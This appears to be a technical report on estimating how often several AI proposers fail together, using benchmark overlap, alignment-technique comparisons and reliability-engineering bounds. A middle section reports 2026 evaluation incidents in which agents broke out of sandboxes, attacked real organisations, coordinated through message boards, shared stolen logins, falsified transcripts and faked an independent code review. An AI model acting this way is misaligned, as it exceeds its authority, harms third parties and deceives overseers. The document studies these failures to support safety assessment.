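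Their model multiplies the assumed fraction by the failure rate of the strongest language model and treats the remaining failures as independent. With a voting program that never fails, raising the fraction from 0 to 1 changed the system's estimated failure rate only from 3.5–6.1% to 3.5–7.1%. Most of the estimated failures came from the two weaker models outvoting the strongest, and the fraction hardly affects those.

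Shared causes matter much more to an evaluator that needs only one correct answer, because it is sure to fail only when all three models fail. At the upper ends of the published estimates, raising the fraction from 0 to 1 increases the all-fail rate from about 0.14% to 3.6%, a factor of about 25. A designer therefore cannot assume that the fraction makes little difference in a system that selects among proposals, as it did in one that votes.

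The experiment provides almost no evidence about the true fraction. If the two weaker models had failed independently, they should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, all of Gemini's failures concerned one substance, and Qwen's concerned three others. With seven substances, the probability of no overlap by chance is 4/7. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest estimating the fraction from how models disagree on new tasks. This would be better than assuming it, though the estimate would come from common failures rather than rare ones.

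### Comparing training methods

A designer who cannot estimate the fraction can still ask which conditions would cause both proposers' training to fail. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques in this way, using seven general conditions in which a technique might fail. These include sudden leaps in AI capability, models that pretend to be aligned early in training, and tasks on which judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.

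In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds they rate highly. If the raters cannot recognise a subtle flaw, training rewards plans that hide it. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the people with another model, which may miss the same flaw. So two developers who use different raters can give their proposers the same weakness.

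The counts below come from Dung and Mai's table and leave out conditions they consider unclear. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

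| Pair of techniques | Conditions in which both may fail (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation | 6 |
| Human feedback and AI feedback | 5 |
| Human feedback and debate | 4 |
| Human feedback and representation engineering | 2 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 |
| Human feedback and Scientist AI | 0 |

The techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods share the most failure conditions. Training one proposer with human feedback and another with AI feedback therefore gives little protection against both failing together. Debate and representation engineering share one failure condition, dangerous generalisation, in which a model behaves well in training but not in new situations. All seven techniques except Scientist AI are vulnerable to it.

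Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and the entries in their table are judgements rather than measurements. They are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems. They mark it as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Nor does the number of weaknesses two techniques share give the probability that they fail together. Two techniques that share one weakness could fail together more often than two that share five, if the condition that triggers that one weakness is much more likely to occur.

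### Where the inference fails

Proposers with no other known cause in common can still fail together because the task they share can lead them all into error. The geometric shortcut in the missile programs is one example. In Bishop's account of the NASA study of inertial guidance programs, even two unrelated faults led to many joint failures. Both affected the part of the program that detects broken sensors and were likely to cause errors when a sensor's status changed. Two AI proposers could similarly mishandle an expired password, one by repeating a payment and the other by skipping it. Every set of proposers shares the task, so an inventory that lists no other shared cause does not establish independence.

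A shared cause need not produce shared failures. When teams in England, Norway and Finland compared the programs they had written from a common specification, they found seven faults, all caused by omissions or ambiguities in that specification. Five of the faults each appeared in only one program, because the teams had interpreted the text differently. Similarly, most of Schreiber and Goldstein's models did not become consistently misaligned after the same flawed training. A long list of shared causes is a reason to expect overlapping failures, but its length does not measure the overlap.

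Designers can test a cause they control by changing it for one proposer and checking whether joint failures become rarer. For example, they can give one proposer a different search tool or have a second person write its task description from scratch. The results will depend on the cause. In Lim and Neo's audit, adding one rule to the instructions eliminated a failure that all three models shared, whereas changing the style of the prompt hardly reduced overlap in the programs Nogueira and colleagues studied. Designers cannot test training data this way because they cannot change it once a model is finished.

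For those causes, a designer has to rely on what developers disclose, which is often little. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI does not describe the procedure behind its fine-tuning service, and Dung and Mai say it is not publicly known whether the company's models were trained with AI feedback. Knowing that two models come from different companies is a poor substitute for this information, since a Google model and a Writer model made nearly identical benchmark errors.

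Published records can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that some of the open models they had planned to use had the same initial parameters, although their creators had released them as a set with different ones. They had to train two new models to make their comparison. A designer who gets no answer about whether the proposers share a teacher or training set should therefore assume that they do, and should ask for evidence even when a developer says that they don't.

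## Incidents in which several developers' models failed alike

Before 2026, there was hardly any record of an AI agent attacking a real organisation during a test. Between July and September 2026, four developers and a British government institute reported agents that had acted on real systems outside their authorised scope. These reports show that models from different companies can fail in a way few testers had prepared for. They provide much less information about how often two models would fail this way on the same task.

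| Models | When | Test environment | Internet access | What the reports describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An internal OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol | July | OpenAI's own | Agents broke through the isolation | About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face |
| Four Claude models | From January | Built by the firm Irregular | Open by mistake | Break-ins in four incidents |
| Google's Gemini | May | Built by Irregular | Open by mistake | Break-ins at three companies |
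| A Meta model | Reported in August | Built by Irregular | Open by mistake | Access to outside systems |
| OpenAI models, in a separate case | Reported in August | Built by Irregular | Open by mistake | Access to outside systems |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | July | The British institute's own | Open on purpose | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |

All of these were cybersecurity tests, in which the agent's task is to break into a computer system. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the service that supplied their software packages. They then used login details found online to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of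 the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

The Claude models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. They were falsely told that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

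The British AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a total of 122 attempts at two simulated networks. In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

### A common fault in the test environment

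Irregular tests models for several leading developers. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* links Irregular's environments to the incidents at Anthropic and Meta and to the separate OpenAI case. An Irregular spokesperson, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), said that Google's tests had the same problem as the others. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini, too, was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one.

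Four developers' models failed after the same kind of mistake by one supplier. *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the supplier's own post-mortem blamed human oversight. The mistake made it possible for each model to reach real systems, and it also gave the Claude models a false belief. Anthropic considers its first three incidents closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models' alignment.

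A similar mistake could make several AI proposers fail together. If the task description wrongly says that a hospital's live database is a test copy, two proposers from different companies may both recommend wiping it. This would be a real joint failure, but the remedy would be to correct the description rather than add a third company's model, which would receive the same false statement.

However, the fault at Irregular can't explain everything in the table, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own environment, and AISI had opened its internet connection deliberately.

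### Signs of a common disposition

OpenAI and Anthropic models exceeded their scope in environments built by different organisations, and in AISI's tests they did so on the same set of challenges. A single faulty environment is therefore unlikely to explain the behaviour.

Many of these runs also involved a blocked task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that the OpenAI agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. In some of AISI's runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the scope. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's internal model turned to real companies after they had trouble reaching their fictional targets. The difficulty functions of several developers' models may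 therefore all be high on tasks that seem possible only by unauthorised means.

AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so a blocked task does not fully explain it. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. But Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior* describes experiments in a simulated company where some agents took offensive cyber actions even though they had only routine work, such as research and maintaining backups.

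The models differed more in what they did once there were signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic's internal model stopped, and Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Anyone estimating overlap therefore has to state what counts as a failure. All these models failed if any unauthorised access counts, but if only continuing after recognising a real target counts, Opus 4.7 failed and Gemini did not.

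Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from the differences between its models because nobody had set up a controlled comparison. The four Opus 4.7 runs all used one scenario, and no other model is known to have faced the same evidence in the same order.

### Influence between agents

Isolating proposers can prevent influence, in which one agent fails because of something another agent did, but shared causes affect even proposers that have no contact.

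According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents influenced one another, so this is not equivalent to 700 failures in 1,200 separate trials. They noticed one another's activity in the shared package service, and one began leaving messages there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over 1,000 messages. Another agent then started dividing up the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with this coordinator. OpenAI reports that one agent posted 14 sets of login details for the others to use.

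Two very different tendencies could produce the same count. In the first, an isolated agent would start such an attack only once in 1,000 runs, but 58% of agents would join once they heard of one. With 1,200 agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one starts an attack, and about 700 would then take part. In the second, 58% of agents would attack without any contact, which again gives about 700. Two isolated agents would both attack in one pair in a million in the first case, but in about one pair in three in the second.

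Some evidence suggests that parts of the behaviour did not depend on contact. METR found that agents had set up a different message board about five hours before the main one. OpenAI says that two agents independently took control of the machine that hosted their test environment. But both ran the same internal model, which OpenAI had trained while an earlier message board existed, so some influence may have come through training. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement isn't clearly separate evidence either, because one of its agents used login details from the message board and another reproduced a technique that an agent running the internal model had already used.

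Agents can influence each other without running at the same time. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained administrator access with material that the earlier attackers had left behind. Keeping proposers separate therefore requires both blocking messages between them and giving each an environment without files, accounts or notes from earlier runs.

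An agent can also exert influence by faking a second opinion. According to the technical report that Willison quotes, the Mythos 5 agent created a second account and used it to post a comment claiming to have reviewed the malicious code and found nothing wrong. The agent's summarised reasoning included a plan to delay the comment so that it would look independent. An evaluator that counted favourable reviews would have counted the same agent twice.

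### What the disclosures leave out

AISI's report comes closest to giving a joint failure rate, because it gives the number of runs by two developers' models on the same challenges. Mythos 5 exceeded its scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did not do so in any of their 44 combined runs. If each model's rate was the same on both simulated networks and the runs were independent, a run of Mythos 5 and a run of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same task would both exceed the scope about 0.6% of the time.

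These totals don't show whether the two models failed on the same network. Suppose each model made half its runs on each network. If all ten affected runs were on one network, the joint failure rate is 1.2% and the dependence ratio is 2. If the two models failed on different networks, the rate and the ratio are both zero. With only one affected run, GPT-5.6 Sol's true failure rate could be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 15%, even before allowing for the agents that reused others' accounts.

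Other disclosures give totals that are not comparable. Anthropic first reported six affected runs among 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000, and AISI's rate of 10 in 122 is nearly 2,000 times higher. However, Anthropic counted break-ins, whereas AISI counted any unsanctioned action, and many of Anthropic's runs may have had no open connection. ETV Bharat's account of the Google tests doesn't give the number of runs. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, a rare negative result, but it did not say how many runs it scanned.

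The known cases are also those that somebody happened to discover. AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further case as severe. The incidents go back to January, so the cluster of announcements from July to September partly reflects when developers began looking.

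Developers may also be less likely to report a model that stops. Google confirmed its May incidents only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them, and said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. If other companies take the same view, the public record will contain too few of the cases that show how models differ.

Reporting can exaggerate overlap as well. Suppose that two developers' models both fail in 10 test scenarios, and only one fails in another 90. Each developer has a 20% chance of discovering its own model's failure. When it does, it alerts the other developer, which then finds any failure in its own model. The record would contain about 18 of the 90 single failures and three or four of the 10 joint ones, so joint failures would appear to make up 17% of cases instead of 10%. Something similar may have happened in late July, when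 Irregular informed all the affected developers about the fault.

The number of entries in an incident database is neither the number of failed runs nor the number of separate causes. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) combines cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in one entry, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers both models in AISI's tests. Such entries are still useful for finding out what can go wrong.

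### A record that would permit an estimate

To estimate a joint failure rate, testers would have to run at least two developers' models many times on each of a large set of tasks, using a simulated internet so that no real organisation could be harmed. Each run would start in a clean environment with no access to the others. The testers could then calculate the joint failure rate from the two models' rates on each task, as for other rare failures. They would need to record the following:

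| Information | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every run, including those without an incident | Calculating failure rates |
| The exact task, and whether it has an authorised solution | Comparing models on the same task, and separating impossible tasks from ordinary ones |
| What the instructions said about access, and what access the agent had | Identifying faults in the environment |
| Messages, files and accounts left by other agents | Identifying influence |
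| Each action outside the scope, and whether the agent stopped by itself | Applying different definitions of failure |
| How the testers searched the transcripts, and how many planted cases they found | Correcting for missed failures |

The testers could help separate the explanations by varying one condition at a time. They could repeat the runs with accurate instructions about internet access, and again with a shared message board. If both models still exceed their scope in isolation and with accurate instructions, a common disposition becomes more likely. Any rise in failures with the message board would measure influence.

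The logs must be stored where the agents cannot alter them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. METR also had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, so people would need to check a random sample of runs in a record of this size, including some that the automatic search had not flagged.

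AISI already tests several developers' models on the same challenges and could publish its results task by task. Independent evaluators are also gaining access inside companies. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees can now assess incidents at Anthropic and publish their findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. To compare developers, METR would need similar access at another company, as well as runs of both companies' models on the same tasks.

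The resulting rate would apply only to the test conditions. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, where the usual safeguards are on and few tasks call for an attack. Estimating the rate for proposers in ordinary use would require runs under ordinary conditions, and probably many more runs, because failures are likely to be rarer there.

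## Combining the evidence into a bound

None of the evidence so far directly gives the joint failure rate for rare failures. An assessor who must approve or reject a system can still calculate a defensible figure without assuming independence. They state how strongly they doubt that the proposers' failures are close to independent, then calculate how much that doubt adds to the joint failure rate. Reliability engineers developed this method for pairs of safety programs, which they call channels.

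### Putting a number on the doubt

*Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) starts from a real licensing case. A protection system with two software channels needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of no more than 1 in a million. The engineers claimed pfds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for the two channels, which they believed were much higher than the true values. They then multiplied the two figures, which assumes that the channels fail independently, and hoped that their pessimism about each channel would outweigh the optimism of that assumption. Littlewood and Povyakalo doubted that anyone could weigh two such different things against each other.

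They instead ask the assessor how likely it is that the failures are *not worse than independent*, meaning that the joint failure rate is no higher than the product of the two failure rates, p_A and p_B. This range runs from no joint failures up to exact independence. An assessor can reasonably be 90% sure of such a range, but not of exact independence, which is a single point on a continuous scale. The doubt, d, is the remaining probability, which is the probability that the failures are worse than independent.

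If the doubt turns out to be justified, the failures could at worst coincide completely, and the joint failure rate would equal the lower of the two failure rates. Let A be the more reliable proposer. The probability that both fail on the next task is then at most

(1 − d) p_A p_B + d p_A.

If each proposer fails once in 1,000 tasks and the doubt is 10%, the first term is 0.9 in a million and the second is 100 in a million. The bound is about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt.

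Joint tests can reduce it. Suppose both proposers attempt N representative tasks and never fail together. Bayes' theorem weights each possible joint failure rate by the probability that it would have produced this clean record. Complete overlap would probably have shown itself, so it loses weight. The most damaging possibility is now an intermediate rate z, high enough to matter but low enough to have escaped notice. With q = p_A p_B, the new bound is the largest value that

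[(1 − d) q (1 − q)ᴺ + d z (1 − z)ᴺ] / [(1 − d)(1 − q)ᴺ + d (1 − z)ᴺ]

takes for any z between q and p_A. Littlewood and Povyakalo prove that no other set of beliefs consistent with the assessor's statements gives a higher average.

In the paper's example, both failure rates are 1 in 1,000, the initial doubt d about independence is 10%, and N = 2,000 joint tests produce no joint failure. The bound is highest when z, the joint failure rate if the failures are not independent, is 54 in 100,000. At that value, the doubt falls to 3.65%, and the bound falls from about 10 in 100,000 before the tests to 2.06 in 100,000 after them. When d is small and N is large, the doubt adds roughly 0.37 × d / [(1 − d)N] to the independent rate, so doubling the number of tests roughly halves that amount.

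The result is an average over the assessor's uncertainty, whereas the 3/n bound is a 95% confidence limit. In the example, the assessor still gives almost 4% probability to a joint rate 26 times the bound. Littlewood and Povyakalo caution that only the average is sure to be conservative. Under their worst-case beliefs, rates above z have zero probability, which many assessors might find too optimistic.

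The size of the initial doubt largely determines how much testing an assessor needs. The next table is for channels that fail once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 demands, with a target of one joint failure in a million demands. The first and last test counts are Littlewood and Povyakalo's, and the middle one follows from their formula.

| Initial doubt | Bound before testing (per million) | Failure-free joint tests needed |
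|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1 | 43,667 |
| 5% | 5.1 | About 21,000 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 1,055 |

At 1% doubt, the bound nearly meets the target before any joint tests are run, so a thousand tests are enough. The argument for doubt that small therefore needs as much scrutiny as the tests.

Assessors can also work backwards. For a target P, the largest initial doubt that N clean tests can make acceptable is

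d_max = 1 / {1 + [(z − P)/(P − q)] × [(1 − z)/(1 − q)]ᴺ},

where z is again the worst intermediate rate. For the channels in the table, d_max is 2.4% after 10,000 tests, 11.3% after 50,000 and 21.1% after 100,000. An assessor then has to defend only the claim that their doubt is below the limit, which is easier than defending an exact figure.

### Where a figure for the doubt could come from

Littlewood and Povyakalo found one empirical estimate using Knight and Leveson's experiment. A statistical test did not reject the claim "not worse than independent" for 139 of 162 pairs of programs, which suggests a 14.2% doubt that the claim holds for a random pair. This is a weak basis for optimism because the test can fail to reject the claim when there are too few failures to judge, and a pair passes automatically if one of its programs never failed.

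In the arrangement that fits the published counts from the repetition with coding agents, 154 of the 1,128 pairs of programs (also 14%) failed together far more often than chance would predict. Counting only the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once raises that share to 73%. Designers already know that their AI proposers sometimes fail, so the 73% figure is more relevant to them. But it comes from one task and mostly from one geometric mistake, so it can't serve as a general estimate.

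Better figures would require records from systems in use. Littlewood and Povyakalo wanted operators to log every time one channel failed and the other prevented an accident, and they had seen no published data of this kind. The operator of a proposer-evaluator system could keep such a log from the first day.

The method extends to larger sets of proposers, because its proof needs only a threshold and an upper limit. For three proposers, the threshold could be the product of all three failure rates, and the limit could be the lowest joint failure rate of any pair. The assessor's doubt must then apply to a stronger claim than independence between pairs, since all three proposers can fail together more often than that product even when every pair is independent.

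When failures are common enough to count, an assessor can avoid stating a doubt. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure how often each agent, pair and group of three succeeds, allowing for sampling error. A program then searches all the joint distributions that fit these measurements for the least favourable one. In a test of four agents on 717 tasks, the measurements of single agents and pairs guaranteed that all four would succeed at least 25% of the time. Adding groups of three raised this to 41%. The same search can find the highest all-fail rate consistent with the measurements, but it is little help when failures are so rare that the counts are zero.

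### A component that may have no critical faults

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a system that either of two channels can bring to a safe state, such as a reactor that either of two protection systems can shut down. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is so simple that it may be "perfect", meaning that it will never fail in a critical way however long it runs. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the dependence between two failure rates by asking whether channel B is perfect instead of how often it fails.

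Let r be the probability that B is imperfect. The proof has three steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The system's failure rate is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
2. B's perfection is a fixed property of B that holds or fails to hold for all tasks at once. Once p_A and r are known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails on a randomly drawn task.
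3. The probability of both is therefore p_A × r, and the system's failure rate is at most p_A × r.

The second step would not work with B's failure rate in place of r, because A and B may tend to fail on the same tasks. The proof avoids this problem by assuming the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

Dependence returns because nobody knows p_A and r exactly. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the requirements. If they did, A fails once in 10,000 tasks and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If they did not, A fails once in 100 tasks and B has a 50% chance of being imperfect. p_A then averages 109 in 100,000 and r averages 5.9%, and the product of these averages is 6.4 in 100,000. But p_A and r are both high if the developers misunderstood the requirements, so the correct average of p_A × r is 50 in 100,000, nearly eight times as high.

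Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C that some shared flaw, such as a wrong requirement, makes the whole system certain to fail. If C absorbs all the dependence between the assessor's beliefs, the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average values for p_A and r when there is no such flaw. With C at 1 in 100,000, P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, and improving either channel would not reduce this half. British assessors commonly refuse to accept any claim below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and Littlewood and Rushby interpret such limits as an allowance for flaws of this kind.

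### From perfect to nearly perfect

Testing can hardly distinguish a perfect program from one that fails once in a billion tasks. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore call a channel *quasi-perfect* if its failure rate is below some very small number ε. If r now stands for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the system's failure rate is at most

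ε(1 − r) + p_A r.

The first term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect, in which the system can't fail more often than B does. The second term is the earlier bound.

This change makes long tests more useful. In one illustration where ε is one in a million, the upper limit on r falls from 74% to 0.014% as the number of clean tests rises from 100,000 to 10 million. The corresponding limit on the probability that B is not strictly perfect stays at 76%, because a very low failure rate fits the record just as well as perfection does.

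Another of their examples shows why an assessor must say which kind of bound they are giving. The assessor sets ε at one in 10 million, is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and is 95% confident that r is below 1%. The two 5% doubts add up to at most 10%, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system fails less than twice in 10 million demands. But the average failure rate could be as high as 5%, because these beliefs allow a 5% chance that the system always fails. If the assessor is also certain that A fails at most once in 1,000 demands and that r is at most 10%, the bound on the average falls to about 5 in a million.

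### Whether a neural proposer could qualify

A large language model is a poor candidate for perfection. Littlewood and Rushby would support a claim of perfection with a precise specification, a formal proof that the program meets it, and tests without failure. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it currently infeasible to understand machine learning systems well enough to support such a claim, because their behaviour comes from training examples and their internal workings are opaque. A model that picks its tokens at random may also have a small probability of producing a harmful plan on any task, which would rule out strict perfection.

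Quasi-perfection looks more attainable, but Zhao and colleagues' method requires some initial probability that the channel is strictly perfect. Without it, any number of failure-free tests may add almost nothing to the assessor's confidence, because the failure rate could lie just above ε. A designer could make stronger assumptions about the likely failure rates, but would still need many more than 1/ε representative tests. A designer who could show in this way that one proposer met the system's whole target would not need the second proposer to meet it.

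A small conventional program with a narrow job is a better candidate. For example, before any command that deletes patient records, it could check that a recent copy exists on a separate machine and that a trial restoration has succeeded. Engineers can specify and analyse such a program. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that strong prior confidence also makes tests more valuable. If an assessor is 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Without that prior confidence, they give only even odds of another n.

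The checker must examine the outcome that matters and have the authority to act on it. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 with plenty of fuel in its other tanks. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The requirements gave the wrong way to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy. Similarly, a backup checker would offer little protection if an evaluator could overrule it whenever the proposers seemed confident.

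Many properties can't be checked so simply. A program can confirm that a copy of a database exists, but deciding whether a treatment plan respects a patient's wishes requires interpreting language. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the same difficulty for self-driving cars, whose guards need machine learning to perceive the road. Vetoes can also cause harm, because a checker that wrongly blocks a migration may leave a hospital without a working database.

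### A worked assessment

Suppose two proposers from different developers plan database migrations for hospitals. A plan fails if it would destroy patient records beyond recovery. Earlier simulator tests, which covered the known ways of losing records, put each proposer's failure rate at 1 in 1,000. All the figures here are invented, except those repeated from earlier results.

If the failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be one in a million, but the benchmark evidence makes independence hard to defend. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.71, somewhat below the average Chen measured in mathematics, implies that B would share 17% of A's failures at their individual failure rates. The assessor therefore considers a weaker claim, that the joint failure rate is at most ten times the independent rate, or 10 in a million. Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula still works if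 q is set to this threshold.

The assessor must now decide how much to doubt the weaker claim:

- **Benchmark overlap.** The copula's prediction exceeds the threshold 17 times over, but it extrapolates from common errors, so the assessor starts with a doubt of 80%.
- **Search result.** A red team finds no shared failure. In a trial, it had found 25 of 40 planted faults of the size that would break the threshold, and it had raised no false alarms. With a power of 62.5%, the clean search cuts the odds of a problem from 4 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, which is a doubt of 60%.
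- **Structural judgement.** The proposers use different search tools and separately written task descriptions, but neither developer will say whether the models learned from a common teacher. A shared-cause fraction of just over 1% would break the threshold. One assessor might stay at 60%, while another might return to 80% or go to 90%.

These steps combine judgement with calculation, and another assessor could reasonably start elsewhere. The table gives the bound for several doubts, including an optimistic 10%, before and after joint tests without a joint failure:

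| Doubt | No joint tests (per million) | 2,000 tests (per million) | 100,000 tests (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 30 | 10 |
| 60% | 604 | 200 | 14 |
| 80% | 802 | 370 | 17 |
| 90% | 901 | 560 | 21 |

With 2,000 tests, the disagreement between 60% and 90% changes the bound almost threefold. With 100,000, it changes the bound by only half, so running more simulations would settle more than arguing about the doubt. The bound can't fall below the threshold of 10, however many tests the proposers pass.

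The assessor must not have used the joint tests to choose the doubt, or the same evidence would count twice. The formula also assumes no joint failures, so it doesn't apply if one occurs. One joint failure in 100,000 tests would give a 95% upper limit of 47 in a million on the joint failure rate from the count alone. An assessor who can't defend any figure for the doubt should not use the formula. Zhao and colleagues call refusing to speculate the "safe and honest option" in that case.

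This bound covers only tasks on which both plans fail. On about 2,000 tasks in a million, exactly one plan fails, and the evaluator has to avoid it. If the evaluator chooses the failing plan in 1% of those cases, that adds 20 harmful plans per million tasks, more than the 14 from joint failures at 60% doubt.

### Failure types outside the tests

After 100,000 clean tests, the assessor who started with a doubt of 60% has a doubt of 27%. That improvement applies only to the kinds of task and failure that the tests could reveal. Suppose hospitals later adopt a storage system that the simulator does not include, and both proposers misunderstand how it deletes old copies. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds that they share this flaw by

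P(clean record, if they share the flaw) / P(clean record, if they do not).

No test involves the new storage system, so the flaw can't affect the record. The record is equally probable with or without the flaw, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of a flaw that appears in the tests but that the marker never recognises. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore limit their guarantees to the tested tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents.

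For unobserved failure types, the defensible default is to assume full overlap, so that the joint failure rate equals the rate for a single proposer. Tieman and Markou's benchmark comparison gives only weak support to the argument that proposers with little overlap on known failures probably also differ on unknown ones. The default should stand until a backtest shows that this argument can yield a reliable joint failure rate, which none has done so far.

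To calculate it, the assessor needs the share of real tasks that fall outside the tests and a proposer's failure rate on those tasks. Both are judgements, although logs of live requests can help with the first. Possible values give the following joint failures per million tasks:

| Share of tasks outside the tests | One proposer's failure rate on them | Joint failures with full overlap | Joint failures if independent |
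|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

With the middle row, the hospital system's total is 134 harmful plans per million tasks, of which 14 come from joint failures of tested kinds, 20 from the evaluator's mistakes and 100 from unobserved types. Further tests in the same simulator could lower only the 14. To lower the 100, the designer could send unfamiliar tasks to a person or extend the simulator to cover them.

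The backup checker could also help, because it looks for a restorable copy whatever led to the deletion. If it has a 1% chance of being imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby's argument reduces the 134 per million to about 1.3. The assessor then adds their allowance, C, for a shared flaw, such as a wrong idea of what counts as a restorable copy. If the assessor sets C at 1 in 100,000, a value taken from nuclear practice, the total is about 11 per million. The total rises to about 101 per million if C is 1 in 10,000, and the checker then removes only a quarter of the estimated risk.
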